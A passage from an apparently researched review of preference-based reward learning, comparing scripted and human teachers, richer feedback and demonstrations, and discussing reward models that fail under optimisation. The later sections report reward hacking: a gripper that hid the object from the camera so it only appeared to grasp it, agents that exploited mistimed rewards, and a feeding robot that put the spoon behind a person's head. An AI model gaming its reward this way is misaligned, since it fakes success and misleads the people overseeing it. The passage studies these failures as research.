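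- Before anyone compares clips, the agent practises without a task and tries to reach as many different states as it can. The first clips then show varied behaviour, whereas it may be hard to choose between two untrained robots that are both twitching on the floor.
- The agent stores its past experience. Whenever new answers change the reward model, the program recalculates the reward of every stored step, and the agent learns from those steps again. The policy-gradient methods used in 2017 mostly discard old experience.

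SURF, from 2022, also trains on pairs that nobody has judged. If the reward model is very confident about which clip a person would choose, SURF treats the prediction as an answer. This works if confident predictions are usually right, but if the model has learned to reward red objects when the person cares about large ones, it will add its own mistakes to the data. SURF also makes extra examples from real answers, for instance by trimming the clips slightly.

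Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot preference learning first trains the reward model on comparisons from other tasks, so that it can adapt to a new task from relatively few new comparisons. This saves work for the person teaching the new task, but a person or script still has to answer the comparisons for the earlier tasks, and those tasks have to resemble the new one closely enough to be useful.

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues first train a network to represent how the agent's actions change its surroundings, which requires no human answers. They then learn the reward from that representation. They claim this is ten times as efficient, which would mean a method needs 50 human answers instead of 500.

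More comparisons don't always help. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* gives scores for agents trained on 3,400 or 6,800 comparisons, without demonstrations. Doubling the number raised the score from 40 to 100 in Breakout and from 1,400 to 1,600 in Enduro. It made no difference in Pong, and the score fell from 4,000 to 3,000 in BeamRider and from 7,800 to 5,800 in Qbert. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but they suggest that the number of comparisons wasn't the main limit on these agents' scores.

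PEBBLE and SURF, like most work in this field, relied heavily on scripted teachers in their tests. Their savings are therefore in the number of answers needed from a program that knows the true reward, and it is a separate question whether an agent could learn from equally few human answers.

### Scripted teachers and real ones

Basic scripted teachers never make mistakes. B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee, Smith and colleagues released in 2021, makes them less perfect in five ways:

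- A stochastic teacher chooses at random, with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula.
- A myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of the clip.
- A teacher that makes mistakes sometimes reports the opposite of its real choice.
- A teacher that skips refuses to answer when neither clip shows anything useful.
- A teacher that allows ties calls two clips equal when their totals are close.

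B-Pref's five simulated teachers are a harder test than a scripted teacher that makes no mistakes, but they all still base their judgments on the reward in each clip. None of them compares clips by regret, misjudges the agent's ability or has goals of its own. A method can therefore work well despite the mistakes these teachers make and still misinterpret a person who means something else by "better".

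*Preference Transformer* (2023) compared human and scripted answers to the same pairs of clips and found that, in every task tested, the two often disagreed. Its reward model gives different moments in a clip different weights and takes earlier events into account, so it drops the assumption that a clip's appeal is a simple sum.

The choice of teacher can also affect which algorithm looks best. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) repeated its human experiments with a script in place of the human teachers. Two methods did about as well as before, but a third, which combined the Preference Transformer with the algorithm CQL, did significantly worse. A researcher who tested only with the script might have rejected a method that works with people.

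In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) collected answers from a crowd for three simulated tasks (standing, walking and running) and found that scripted answers were a good substitute in some circumstances. Agents did better with human answers early in training and with scripted ones later, probably because people can recognise promise in a failed attempt, while a script is better at telling two competent attempts apart. They conclude that scripts are suitable for developing a method and for testing the effect of removing its parts.

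Scripted labels that include realistic mistakes still leave out some of the difficulty of learning from people. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists two other differences between its scripted labels and human ones. Its script gave the exact return of each clip instead of a choice between clips, and people have time to label only a small part of the data.

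### When people want different things

Metcalf and colleagues also tried training only on pairs that their human judges largely agreed on. This didn't meaningfully improve the agents, so disagreement isn't just noise that researchers can filter out. Some of it may come from people wanting different things.

The standard formula can't distinguish disagreement between people from uncertainty within each person. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a fast robot and 40 percent a steady one, and all of them are certain. The reward model that best fits their pooled answers gives the fast clip a total reward only 0.41 higher, just as it would if everyone were unsure and leaned slightly towards speed. An agent that maximises this reward will be fast every time, which suits the majority and ignores the preference of the other 40 percent.

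A separate reward for each person would avoid this, but few people will answer enough questions to train one. It may also be impractical for a manufacturer. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered exoskeletons for medical use, for which American regulations require software validation and clinical evaluation. Their method, PREC, aims for a small number of policies:

1. A network learns from everyone's recordings, without any labels, to predict how each action changes the robot's state.
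2. The program assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains their labels.
3. It retrains each group's reward model on its members' labels, and gives other users' labels a small weight so that a small group doesn't rest on too little data. It then repeats steps 2 and 3.
4. It trains one policy for each group.

The tests of PREC used 30 scripted users and four simulated walking robots. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as energy use, posture and regularity of gait, and labelled 50 or 100 clips as good or bad. When PREC had to form five groups, the separation between them scored 0.54 on a standard scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative. With two groups, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.64 and 0.62.

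The policies for three and five groups satisfied users better than a single shared policy, both on average and among the least satisfied 30 percent. They also did better than a separate policy for each user, because 50 labels were too few to learn one person's taste reliably. These results largely held when Kim and colleagues altered 16 or 28 percent of the labels using B-Pref's mistakes.

A good-or-bad label carries no more information than a choice between two clips. PREC benefits from tracking which user gave each label. But every scripted user cared about the same three qualities, and real people may care about things nobody has listed. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

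### Comparing on several criteria

One person can also be torn between two clips. In one, a robot plates a piece of toast with its fingers, which is unhygienic. In the other, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. The person would find it hard to say which clip is better overall, but easy to say which is cleaner.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) therefore has people compare two full recordings on several criteria, such as speed, hygiene and smoothness. Its reward model takes a recording and a criterion named in ordinary words, and scores the recording on that criterion. The policy then trains on recordings of varied quality, with all the scores as part of its input. When the robot works, the prompt specifies high scores, much as Recap's prompt always specifies a positive action.

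They tried this on four tasks with a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per method on each task. For comparison, they trained a second set of robots on just one answer per pair of recordings, which was the choice of the better recording overall. This set used more pairs, so that the total number of answers was similar. A third set of robots copied the demonstrations and any successful attempts.

| Task | Several criteria | One overall choice | Copying |
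|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plate toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The cube task somewhat exaggerates the advantage, because it used three bowls and people had no way to tell a robot trained on overall quality which one they wanted. Without that task, the averages are 73, 39 and 40 percent, still a large difference.

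The gain may not come entirely from the richer answers. In a simulated task of moving two objects into containers, robots trained on several criteria succeeded 84 percent of the time, while robots trained the same way on overall choices succeeded 79 percent of the time. But when the researchers averaged the detailed scores into one number and used it to weight the examples the policy copied, success fell to 18 percent. In that task, therefore, how the policy was trained mattered far more than how detailed the answers were. Torne and colleagues don't report the same check for the real robot.

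Asking about several criteria also takes longer per pair, although people watch each recording only once. For the toast task, people gave about 1,477 answers on 295 pairs, or about five per pair. Torne and colleagues found that each answer took a little over half as long as a single overall choice, so each pair must have taken about 2.7 times as long as it would with one overall choice.

People had less freedom to choose the criteria than the title suggests. According to the appendix, the researchers fixed them in advance for three of the four real tasks. Only the people judging the toast wrote their own, using 41 different wordings that fell into six topics. The results are strong evidence for asking people about several criteria at once, but weaker evidence for letting them choose the criteria.

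### Asking for reasons

A person's stated reason can help when the clips can't show what they care about. Suppose every pair has one clip of a robot picking up a large red box and one of it picking up a small blue box, and the person always prefers the large red one. A reward model can fit these choices equally well by size or by colour, and more pairs of the same kind won't show which one matters.

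Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A simplified version of their method shows how it works. Let the score of a clip be

$$R = a \times \text{size} + b \times \text{redness}$$

where the large red box counts as 1 on both and the small blue one as 0 on both. Any $a$ and $b$ with a positive sum explain the choice, including $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which would make the robot prefer a small red box to a large blue one. The method splits the score into the part that matches the stated reason and the part that doesn't. It trains the matching part to explain the choice, so $a$ must be positive, and pushes the rest to be equal for both clips, so $b$ must be close to zero.

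In simulated tests, the researchers trained reward models on 1,000 comparisons per task and then swapped the colours. For picking up the larger cube, models trained without reasons were 60 percent accurate, and those trained with reasons were 82 percent accurate. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy with reasons to 91 percent but made little difference without them. When only a quarter of the answers came with reasons, accuracy was 78 percent.

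More varied clips can supply some of the information that reasons do. When the models trained on four tasks at once, with the larger cube red in two and blue in the other two, accuracy for picking rose to 71 percent without reasons, compared with 77 percent with them. For pulling a cube, the model without reasons did better, at 91 percent against 86. A designer who suspected that the model was confusing size with color could also show people a large blue box next to a small red one and learn from their choice alone which feature mattered.

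A script supplied both the choices and the reasons, so every reason was relevant and correct. People may give a reason that comes to mind easily instead of the real reason for their choice, and the method would then steer the reward model towards the wrong feature.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose the better clip in each of 350 pairs showing a simulated off-road vehicle, and to tick reasons from a list, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The researchers added the reward learned from these answers, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, to an ordinary task reward. Three people then rated the resulting behaviour without knowing which method had produced it.

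| How the reward model trained | Preferred in blind ratings (weight 0.1) | Preferred in blind ratings (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and a smoothing penalty | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and the penalty | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Reasons roughly doubled or tripled the ratings. But a mathematical penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards, which needs no human input, did at least as well alone, and adding reasons to it made no clear difference. The learned reward may have been too erratic, and the reasons may have helped by steadying it. Reasons did seem to help the vehicle keep its distance from obstacles, and average clearance was largest at both weights when the researchers combined reasons with the penalty. Three raters and 350 comparisons are too few to settle how much the reasons themselves contributed.

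### Experiments that could settle the dispute

To find out what people's choices mean, researchers need to repeat the delivery game experiment with a task whose reward people haven't been told. Using the same human answers, they could train one reward model that assumes people choose by partial return, one that assumes they choose by regret, and one that allows for the judge's beliefs about the agent. They could then test which model best predicts new answers from the same people, and which produces behaviour those people prefer. They could also tell half the judges how clumsy the agent is and check whether the third model predicts how their choices change.

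A fair comparison would measure how much information people give per hour of their time, since giving a reason or judging on five criteria takes longer than making a bare choice. Groups given equal time could make overall choices, compare on several criteria or explain their choices, and every group's policy would be trained in the same way, with the same smoothing penalty. Another group would make only bare choices, but between pairs selected to separate likely explanations for a choice, such as size and colour. The final test would use new objects and surroundings in which accidental cues no longer match the goal, and would report how satisfied the least satisfied people were. If the selected pairs worked as well as the richer answers, the problem would be how current methods choose which pairs to show people. If they did clearly worse, a bare choice would carry too little information for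 these goals.

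## Whether showing or judging teaches more

People can only compare behaviour the agent has already produced. If a robot has never turned a door handle, there is no clip of it doing so for anyone to prefer. Disapproval teaches the agent even less, because it rules out only one movement among thousands, whereas a demonstration shows one that works.

Demonstration requires someone who can do the task with the agent's body, which practically rules out tasks such as Hopper's backflip. An agent that copies a person also tends to be no better than that person, and is often worse because its errors compound. The expert game tester who recorded demonstrations for one set of Atari experiments averaged −8 in Pong, a losing score, so even a perfect copy would lose on average.

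### Nine Atari games taught both ways

Those experiments, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, are the main early test of showing against judging. The researchers, from DeepMind and OpenAI, hid the scores of nine games and trained agents in four ways:

- copying the tester's recordings, with no comparisons
- learning from comparisons alone, as in 2017
- copying the recordings first, then learning from comparisons as well
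- doing both, with extra comparisons in which a program always preferred a clip of the tester to a clip of the agent's early play

Agents in the last three groups trained on 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 comparisons. A scripted teacher made the comparisons in most runs. The table gives average scores with 6,800 comparisons. The last column is for the fourth group.

| Game | Tester | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations and comparisons |
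|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Points are so rare in these games that most of the scripted teacher's comparisons end in a tie, as happened in Enduro in 2017. In Hero, extra comparisons made no difference unless the agent also had demonstrations.

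Demonstrations also took little human time. The researchers assumed that a person can answer 750 comparisons an hour, so 6,800 take about nine hours. At the game's normal speed, the five recordings of Montezuma's Revenge take 20 minutes, and the longest set, for Qbert, takes 84. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Qbert, agents trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents trained with 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the recordings, usually a single game, helped a good deal, and half worked about as well as the full set.

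Demonstrations can limit an agent's performance. In Enduro, the tester who gave the demonstrations scored 641 on average, and agents trained on comparisons alone scored two and a half times as much. The likely cause is a rule in the learning algorithm that requires the tester's action to have a higher estimated value than any other action by a fixed margin, even when another action is better. When the researchers phased this rule out during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent still depended on the tester's example.

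In six of the nine games, though, the agents finished far below the tester, so the demonstrator's skill did not limit them. Skill matters mainly when the demonstrator is mediocre or the task is easy for a machine.

The paper gives inconsistent counts of the games in which comparisons improved on copying alone. The abstract gives seven out of nine, while the results section lists every game except Private Eye, which would be eight. The discussion also gives seven, but for about 1,000 comparisons, so the lower figure may refer to the smallest number of answers. The scores for copying alone appear only in a bar chart, so the count can't be checked against a table, and seven is the safer figure. In Private Eye, comparisons seriously damaged an agent that had learned to copy, unless the program added its automatic preferences for the tester's clips.

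### Judges who tried to guide the agent

The researchers also had contractors answer the comparisons for agents that had copied the demonstrations. In most games, the contractors' answers worked about as well as the scripted teacher's. They gave better results only in BeamRider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but their answers suggest they were trying to help the agent. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could therefore gain by letting the ball drop, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized the agent for dying, although dying loses no points in the game, and it became passive. They also preferred clips where it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This should have helped,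 but it produced what the researchers call "reward pits", places where the agent repeats a fruitless movement because the movement itself earns reward, as the virtual dog did when it paced in front of its bed.

This is a warning against using comparisons where a demonstration is needed. A person who prefers the clip in which the character walks towards a ladder wants it to go on and climb, but the reward model may learn only that walking there is good. A recording of the whole route avoids this problem because it includes the climb. In 2017, by contrast, people's sense of progress helped in Enduro, perhaps because a car that keeps moving towards the traffic ahead eventually overtakes it, so there is no place to get stuck.

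The evidence is weaker than the contrast between human and scripted feedback suggests. Each human result comes from a single run. The test also measured all results by the game's score, but a person can reasonably think that dying in Montezuma's Revenge is bad even if the score doesn't penalize it. The agent may have lost points because it learned what the contractors wanted.

### Ranking imperfect demonstrations

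Copying ties the agent to the demonstrator's level, but recordings of poor play can still show which direction is better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, had agents learn from demonstrations that someone had ranked from worst to best. Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), has two steps:

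1. A program cuts short clips from pairs of recordings and labels the clip from the higher-ranked recording as the better one. A reward model trains on these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss from 2017.
2. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains an agent on the learned reward, with no further help from people.

Suppose three recordings show a robot walking 1, 2 and 3 metres before it falls. A robot that copies the best one walks 3 metres. Standard inverse reinforcement learning also tends to stop there, because it looks for a reward that makes the recordings seem close to ideal. But if someone ranks the longer walks higher, a reward of 1 per metre fits that ranking and gives a 10-metre walk a higher total than any of the recorded ones.

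The method assumes that whatever makes mediocre attempts better than bad ones also makes good attempts better than mediocre ones. If the robot also leaned further forward in each better recording, a reward for leaning would explain the ranking just as well, and an agent that maximised it might fall over. The recordings therefore have to vary in quality, and in ways that separate the goal from its side effects.

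The main Atari tests used 12 recordings per game, made by partly trained agents and ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best recording in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best recording scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best recording scored 13,235. Two of the seven wins are less impressive than they look. In Pong, the reward model came to reward long rallies, and the agent still lost by two points on average. In Qbert, the agent scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best recording, by repeatedly luring an enemy over the edge. No recording contained this trick, and the reward model had not clearly identified it as good. Each T-REX score is also the best of three training runs.

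Using recordings of human novices, T-REX beat the best player in Qbert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but did worse in Ms Pacman and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. Brown and colleagues attribute this to mazes and competing objectives, which Hero also has. In a separate test, people on Mechanical Turk ranked the machine-made recordings by comparing them in pairs. Their choices agreed with the true score 59 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best recording in five of eight games. None of these tests combined human recordings with human rankings, though a person teaching a new task would have to supply both.

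Ranking takes little effort, since twelve recordings make only 66 pairs, while the earlier Atari experiments used thousands of answers. Although its recordings showed far worse play, T-REX scored higher than the combined method from those experiments in Breakout, Qbert and Seaquest. It scored lower in BeamRider, Enduro, Hero and Pong. Brown and colleagues say the combined method's scores took 3,400 comparisons, but the scores match the runs with 6,800. The two projects used different learning algorithms and treated the ends of games differently, so comparing their scores doesn't show which method is better. Still, the T-REX results show that a few dozen judgements can be enough when the recordings already cover a range of behaviour.

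### Minecraft tasks that only people can score

All these Atari tests used a hidden score, but the MineRL BASALT competitions, held in 2021 and 2022, had none. Teams built agents for four tasks in the building game Minecraft: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall and photographing it, penning a pair of animals beside a village house, and building a new house in the village's style. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing the tasks, and judges watched pairs of videos to decide which agent had done better. A rating system like the one used in chess turned these choices into scores.

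In the first year of the MineRL BASALT competition, teams could use any kind of human feedback. For the final check, the organisers retrained the leading agents, allowing up to four days of computing and ten hours of live human help. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that none of the top teams used the live help.

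The first-placed team, KAIROS, wrote much of the behaviour by hand. A network trained on about 82,000 labelled images recognised features such as caves and water, a policy trained by imitation walked to them, and scripts did most of the rest. The second team, Obsidian, used only imitation. The third, NotYourRL, tried the combined method from the Atari experiments but had no time to collect human answers, so it used a program that ranked people's clips above the agent's, the agent's clips above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these rankings with over 80 percent accuracy on every task, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted the version trained by imitation. Because a person is easy to tell from a clumsy agent, the model could predict the rankings without learning what makes a good waterfall.

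In 2022, teams could start from VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned general Minecraft skills by imitation. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives the scores, which the organisers rescaled to average about 0.

| Agent | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | – | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | Scripts combined with trained detectors and imitation | 0.73 |
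| UniTeam (second place) | Copying actions from the most similar recorded moment | 0.13 |
| voggite (third place) | Improved behavioural cloning | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation and a reward model | −0.38 |
| Random actions | – | −1.35 |

The winner, GoUp, scored closer to the cloning baseline than to the weaker human expert. (The text of the paper gives GoUp's score as 2.09, but its scores on the four tasks average 0.73.) Much of its lead over the baseline came from the house-building task, where it used hard-coded routines for pillars, walls and doors.

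The two teams that used preferences scored about the same as plain cloning. This is evidence against comparisons as a practical tool in 2022, but only weak evidence against the idea. Milani and colleagues report that much of KABasalt's effort went into making incompatible software work together. The amounts of human help were also very unequal, with 361 hours of published recordings against ten hours of live feedback for all four tasks.

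Judging isn't always quicker than showing, either. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the recordings and judgements, which the organisers released as a benchmark. Judges spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, or more than five minutes each, because they had to watch two long videos, answer several questions and write a reason. Building a house took a player six and a half minutes on average, and judging a pair of houses took a little over six. Finding a cave took a player one minute, and judging a pair of attempts took five. Just choosing the better video would be faster, but it could hardly take the three to five seconds of the 2017 experiments, since nobody can judge a house from a two-second clip.

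### Choosing among behaviours the agent has copied

An agent that has already learned to imitate many people has less to learn from comparisons. Different players do different things, so the agent will sometimes do what the designer wants. A person then only has to say which behaviour to keep.

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, tested this in Bleeding Edge, a team fighting game. Players start on a small island and run for about ten seconds to one of three jump pads, which launch them to different parts of the main island. The researchers wanted an agent that always used a particular pad. The agent's only input was the screen image, and it controlled the game through a simulated gamepad.

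They first trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of ordinary play. The agent reached one of the three pads in 56 percent of attempts, while random actions never did. Further training on 300 good recordings, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89 percent, with successes spread fairly evenly among the pads. An agent trained only on the 300 recordings failed about twice as often, because it was worse at recovering from small errors.

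A script then ranked the agent's attempts, putting those that reached the chosen pad first, those that reached any other pad second and failures last. Within each group, it preferred faster attempts. A reward model built on the agent's own network predicted these preferences with over 90 percent accuracy after about 100 comparisons. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in less than an hour. A model with the same design but random image features did worse at every number of comparisons. The agent's network had already learned to pick out what mattered on the screen when it learned to play. After reinforcement learning on the first model's reward, the agent consistently reached the chosen pad.

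This suggests that the order matters, with recordings first to give the agent a range of behaviour and judgements second to select from it. But the preference in this experiment was so simple that a designer could instead have sorted the recordings and trained only on those that reached the right pad. Selecting by comparison becomes more useful when the recordings are harder to sort, for instance when the designer wants an opponent that plays fairly. The experiment didn't test such a case, and no person made any of the judgements.

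### Corrections that also count as comparisons

When a person takes over from a robot, they show a better action and reject the one the robot was about to take. HIL-SERL treats the takeover mainly as a demonstration. Two 2026 studies also use it as a comparison between the two actions.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store both actions whenever an operator intervenes. Besides ordinary reinforcement learning on a success reward, they train the policy to reduce

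$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a - a_{\text{person}} \rVert - \lVert a - a_{\text{robot}} \rVert\big)$$

where $a$ is the action the policy would now choose, and the two distances measure how far it is from the person's action and from the one they rejected. The weight $\beta(s)$, between 0 and 1, depends on the state. Where people have intervened, it rises if the person's action has a higher estimated value than the policy's current choice, and falls as the policy catches up. Elsewhere the algorithm pushes it towards 0. If the estimates are 0.8 for the person's action and 0.3 for the robot's, the target is $1/(1+e^{-0.5}) = 0.62$. Once the robot's choice is worth 0.9, the target is 0.48.

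Experiments on a single robot arm compared OHP-RL with five other methods. For OHP-RL and four of the others, the table shows how often the robot succeeded on its own after training.

| Method | How it uses a takeover | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies it | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | Learns action values from it | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | Learns values and stays close to a copy | 100% | 46% | 66% |
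| HACO | Learns only from the person's interventions, with no task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| OHP-RL | Learns values and compares the two actions | 100% | 70% | 68% |

On the sandbag task, OHP-RL and SILRI performed almost equally well when operators steered the robot back to a good path. When operators only moved it away from danger, SILRI's success rate fell to 30 percent and OHP-RL's to 52 percent. This is some of the clearest evidence for treating a correction as a judgement, since a person in a hurry often knows what the robot should stop doing but not what it should do instead. However, OHP-RL succeeded only 34 percent of the time on the bell task without the success reward, so learning what people reject did not replace that reward.

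Carefully adjusting the weight may matter less than Mo and colleagues suggest. A fixed weight of 0.5 lowered success on the bell task to 76 percent. But a version that aimed for 0.5 wherever people had intervened, regardless of the estimated values, also reached 100 percent and was only 0.6 seconds slower. On this task, most of the benefit seems to come from limiting the person's influence to situations like those in which they intervened.

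Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, use the comparison between the robot's action and the person's to stop mistakes that a person corrects from inflating the estimated values. Their method, PACT, trains a small network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how far along the task is. When the estimate drops shortly before a takeover, PACT marks that stretch as faulty. If the robot's action still has a higher estimated value than the person's at the moment of takeover, PACT lowers the values it is learning for the faulty stretch. If the two values are 0.7 and 0.5, for example, it lowers them by the full 0.2 at the end of the stretch but by only 0.01 at the start, where the evidence of a mistake is weaker. PACT also trains the policy directly to move towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

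Across five tasks, PACT's average success rate was 82.5 percent, compared with 58.0 percent for HIL-SERL. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, success rose from 10 to 62.5 percent. Training took 63 minutes on average instead of 81, and operators controlled the robot for 32 percent of its steps instead of 47, so PACT's advantage didn't come from extra human time. In a test on inserting a block, success after half an hour was 90 percent with the full method, 80 percent without the direct training of the policy and 60 percent without the correction of values.

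PACT's correction may go too far. Liu and colleagues compared each method's estimated values in faulty stretches with the returns that followed. HIL-SERL's estimates were too high on all five tasks, while PACT's were too low on all five and further off on four. But those returns include the person's rescue, so a low estimate may be closer to what the robot could have achieved alone.

In both studies, teams tested their own methods and had a classifier that could recognise success. The results show that copying a person's takeover leaves some of its information unused. Neither study establishes whether judging could replace demonstration, because every comparison began with a person skilled enough to steer the robot.

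### Giving both teachers the same number of hours

None of these studies compared people who demonstrated a task with people who spent the same number of hours judging attempts at it. The Atari experiments come closest, since the researchers plotted scores against human time. But a script made most of the judgments, and the human time didn't include the hours the tester had spent becoming good at the games.

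A fair test would measure all the time a person spends from first seeing the task to leaving, including practice with the controls, failed recordings, resetting the scene, and waiting for the robot to produce something worth judging. All the agents would start from the same policy and get the same amount of practice and computing. One group of teachers would only demonstrate, one would only compare, and one would demonstrate first and compare afterwards. A fourth could rank its own demonstrations, as T-REX requires, and a fifth could take over during the robot's attempts.

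The researchers would need to stop at several points, such as after one, three and nine hours. In Atari, the benefit of demonstrations levelled off after a few recordings, so the best way to teach in the first hour may be a poor one by the ninth. The choice of tasks could also decide the result in advance. Inserting a plug favours demonstration because people can steer the robot arm, whereas they can only watch and judge a backflip. A fair set would include both, along with a task that most people can do but few do well, such as folding a shirt neatly. The teachers should include ordinary people as well as laboratory staff, and several agents would have to train on each person's teaching, because results vary so much between runs.

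For tasks without a reliable score, other people would judge the final behaviour without knowing how the agent had learned it. These judges should include people who taught by neither method, since a teacher who has spent nine hours choosing clips may prefer an agent whose behaviour reflects their own habits of judgement. If demonstrating first and comparing afterwards gave the best results on most tasks at nine hours, the practical question would be when to switch from demonstrations to comparisons. If comparisons alone did as well whenever the agent started from a policy already trained on other people's recordings, a new task might need no demonstrations from its own teacher.

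## Whether a learned reward holds up when the agent optimises it

Once a reward model has been trained on people's judgements, the agent learns from the model instead of directly from people. Supporters of learned rewards expect the model to replace human judgement throughout training, even on qualities that nobody thought to write down. Sceptics consider it another proxy, like the CoastRunners score, and expect an agent that trains on it for long enough to find its errors.

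### Why training finds the model's mistakes

A reward model learns from the clips people have judged, so it is usually accurate for similar behaviour. Its scores for other behaviour are guesses. Training moves the agent towards whatever behaviour the model scores highest, whether that behaviour is actually good or the model has overrated it.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a clear example in a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have ignored the sign. In a simplified version, the true reward is minus the distance in centimetres:

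| Where the spoon ends up | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm past the mouth, behind the head | −20 | +20 |

The model is right about the first three positions and would rank any pair of them correctly, but an agent that can choose among all four puts the spoon behind the person's head.

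Purely random errors also lead the agent to overestimate rewards. Suppose several behaviours are equally good, and each prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent picks the behaviour with the highest prediction, that prediction is too high by about 1.5 on average when there are 10 to choose from, and by about 3.2 when there are 1,000. A more thorough search therefore tends to select a behaviour whose reward is overestimated by more.

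### Pong, a gripper and three frozen rewards

The 2017 Pong agents that rallied endlessly without trying to score had trained on early comparisons only. A script answered these comparisons from the true score, so every answer was correct, but according to Christiano and colleagues, the model had learned only part of the reward from the early clips. An untrained agent rarely wins a point, so those clips probably showed far more about missing the ball than about getting it past the opponent.

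OpenAI's gripper, which blocked the camera's view so that it only appeared to be holding the object, failed for another reason. The reward model may have predicted people's choices well, but those choices were wrong, and more answers from the same camera angle would have repeated the mistake.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) tested a finished reward directly. For each of nine games, the researchers took the reward model from their best run, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. No new agent did significantly better than one trained in the usual way, even though having the benefit of all 6,800 comparisons from the first step should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and their scores collapsed while the predicted reward climbed.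 The published curves show only one run per game, so they can't establish how often this happens.

These models had seemed accurate because, in most games, the reward learned from scripted answers followed the true score reasonably well, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. But the researchers had checked this on the play of agents that had already trained successfully. The match was looser over 25 steps, and they suggest that agents can exploit slightly mistimed rewards. For example, if a model gives some reward just before the character picks up a key, an agent may do better by repeatedly approaching the key than by taking it, much as the virtual dog did better by pacing in front of its bed.

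Comparisons also show little about how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 both beat a clip worth 10, so the model needs other pairs to learn the difference between them. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the comparisons did not show how many more points the agent could earn by bringing divers to the surface than by shooting enemies. Partly for this reason, the agent never learned to surface.

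### Accurate models that train bad agents

Tien's team wanted to know whether more data and a clean test would prevent such failures. For each task, they made 324 recordings of a competent agent, adding different amounts of random movement to its behaviour. A script compared every pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They checked each reward model on 1,770 pairs from separate recordings, then trained agents on it for a million steps.

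| Task | Model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch a person's itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

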